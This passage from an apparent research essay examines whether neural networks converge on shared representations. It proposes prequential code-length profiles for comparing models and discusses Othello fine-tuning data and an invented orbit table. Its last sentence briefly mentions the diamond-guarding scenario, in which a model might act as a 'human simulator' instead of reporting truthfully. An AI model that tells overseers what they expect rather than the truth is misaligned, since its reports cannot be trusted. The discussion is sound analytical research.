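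If good prediction requires keeping track of belief states, two networks that predict equally well should both contain them. (Pasts that lead to the same belief state also belong to the same causal state, the unit that statistical complexity counts.) But a task may not require the full state of the world. In Othello, different boards can allow the same moves. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned five types of network on new tasks and found that the networks treated boards with the same legal moves more alike than boards with different legal moves.

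*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes the much broader conjecture that networks will converge on a shared representation of reality as models grow and their data and tasks become more diverse. In this view, images and texts are projections of the same underlying reality. The main evidence is that different networks increasingly agree on which items are similar to each other, even when one network processes images and the other text.

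Several papers from 2026 accept part of this evidence but disagree about what it means:

- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to and notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results.
- According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), vision and language models do agree on relations between items, both nearby and across the whole data set. The agreement becomes much weaker under stricter measures that also compare distances.
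- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a standard similarity score, untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The similarity between trained models was mostly in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

The last result seriously weakens the claim that similarity shows a shared model of reality, because untrained networks have no such model. Networks with matching distances can also give opposite answers. Suppose two networks sort board positions into the same two groups, but one labels the first group as winning and the other labels it as losing. All the distances match, although the networks give opposite evaluations of every position. Information distance has a similar problem with negation.

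### A profile of code lengths

Description length could make these comparisons more systematic if we replaced the single total with a *profile*. Take a trained model M and several new data sets D′₁, D′₂, …, D′ₖ, each with inputs and labels. For each data set, start again from M and calculate the prequential cost

L(D′|M) = −Σₜ log₂ pₜ(yₜ | xₜ),

where pₜ gives the predictions of M after further training on the first t − 1 items. The profile is the list of these costs. A low cost means either that M already predicts the new data well or that it learns to do so quickly.

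In the example of the two coins, the learner that has seen 900 heads and 100 tails has the same total and the same regret as the learner that has seen 100 heads and 900 tails. Now suppose 100 new tosses contain 90 heads. If both learners keep updating their predictions as before, the first needs 47 bits to encode the new tosses and the second needs 261. A learner with no earlier data needs only 51. The second learner does worse than this because it starts out predicting mostly tails and corrects this only gradually.

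Two hypothetical networks model planetary orbits and have the same L(M) and the same L(D|M). The figures in the next table are invented for illustration, and each new data set has 1,000 items.

| New data set | Bits from an untrained network | Bits from model A | Bits from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More orbits of the same kind | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Force on the planet | 10,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
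| Length of the ellipse | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Sum | 30,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |

Model A makes forces easy to learn and model B makes ellipses easy to learn. The column totals don't show this difference, just as Salehi's weights show which theory implies which only if we compare them digit by digit. The profile doesn't show that the models disagree, because the forces and the ellipses both follow from the same orbits. A data set about planets with two suns would be a better test, because such planets still obey Newton's law but generally don't move in ellipses.

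Published measures of transfer contain parts of such a profile. MDL probes give one such measure with the network held fixed. Finzi and colleagues' chess networks differed clearly on one new task but hardly on the other. The closest example is Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study, which fine-tuned Othello networks to answer three questions about the board: whether black or white has more pieces, whether black has more pieces in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more pieces on the edge squares. The table shows the loss after fine-tuning, with the loss for a network that started untrained in brackets. Mamba and Mamba-2 are alternatives to the transformer that carry a running summary of the sequence.

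| Network | Legal moves | Majority | Top or bottom | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.100 (0.497) | 0.086 (0.340) | 0.013 (0.075) |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.149 (0.377) | 0.158 (0.246) | 0.027 (0.099) |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.069 (0.379) | 0.059 (0.258) | 0.012 (0.068) |

The three networks are equally good at producing legal moves, but Mamba has about twice the loss of Mamba-2 on every new task. The untrained networks also differ, so part of this difference comes from the architecture. Measured by the loss in brackets minus the loss beside it, the transformer gained most from its earlier training on the first two tasks, and Mamba gained most on the third. These are losses at the end of fine-tuning, while a prequential code length would also depend on how many examples each network needed to reach them.

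### What a profile can miss

There is no neutral way to choose the data sets. For fixed inputs, every model's prequential code gives the possible sets of labels probabilities that add up to 1, so a model that shortens the code for some labels must lengthen it for others. Vafa and colleagues base their fine-tuning tests on a related result, the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm beats another on average over all possible functions. They generate their tasks from a proposed world-model, so their results show whether a network favours that world-model but, if it doesn't, don't identify the one it has instead.

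A profile also depends on the learning procedure. Rescaling a unit's weights can leave the network's function unchanged but still change the size of the steps that gradient descent takes. The same function can therefore have two different profiles, so profiles don't meet the invariance requirement. The two skull networks would probably have different profiles too, even though they draw the same picture. This sensitivity helps predict how a network will adapt, but a difference between profiles doesn't prove a difference in content.

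We can't avoid this by using the shortest program instead of a particular learner. If Newton's law can be stated in 300 bits, then an exact record of forces needs no more than about 300 bits once the masses and positions are given, whichever model we start from. So the Newtonian and Keplerian networks could differ by at most about 300 bits on that data set. The larger gaps in the invented table are possible only because a real learner has limited data and computing time.

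Finally, two models can have the same profile on every data set we try and still disagree elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that, on the nested arithmetic problems, models shown the whole solution did well on new problems like the training ones but failed when solutions were only modestly longer. Models that saw only the current subproblem stayed accurate. A profile would reveal this difference only if it included longer solutions. Researchers can add those because they know the right answers to the arithmetic problems. They can't do the same for the AI that guards the diamond, because nobody can correctly label the scenes on which the direct translator and the human simulator differ.
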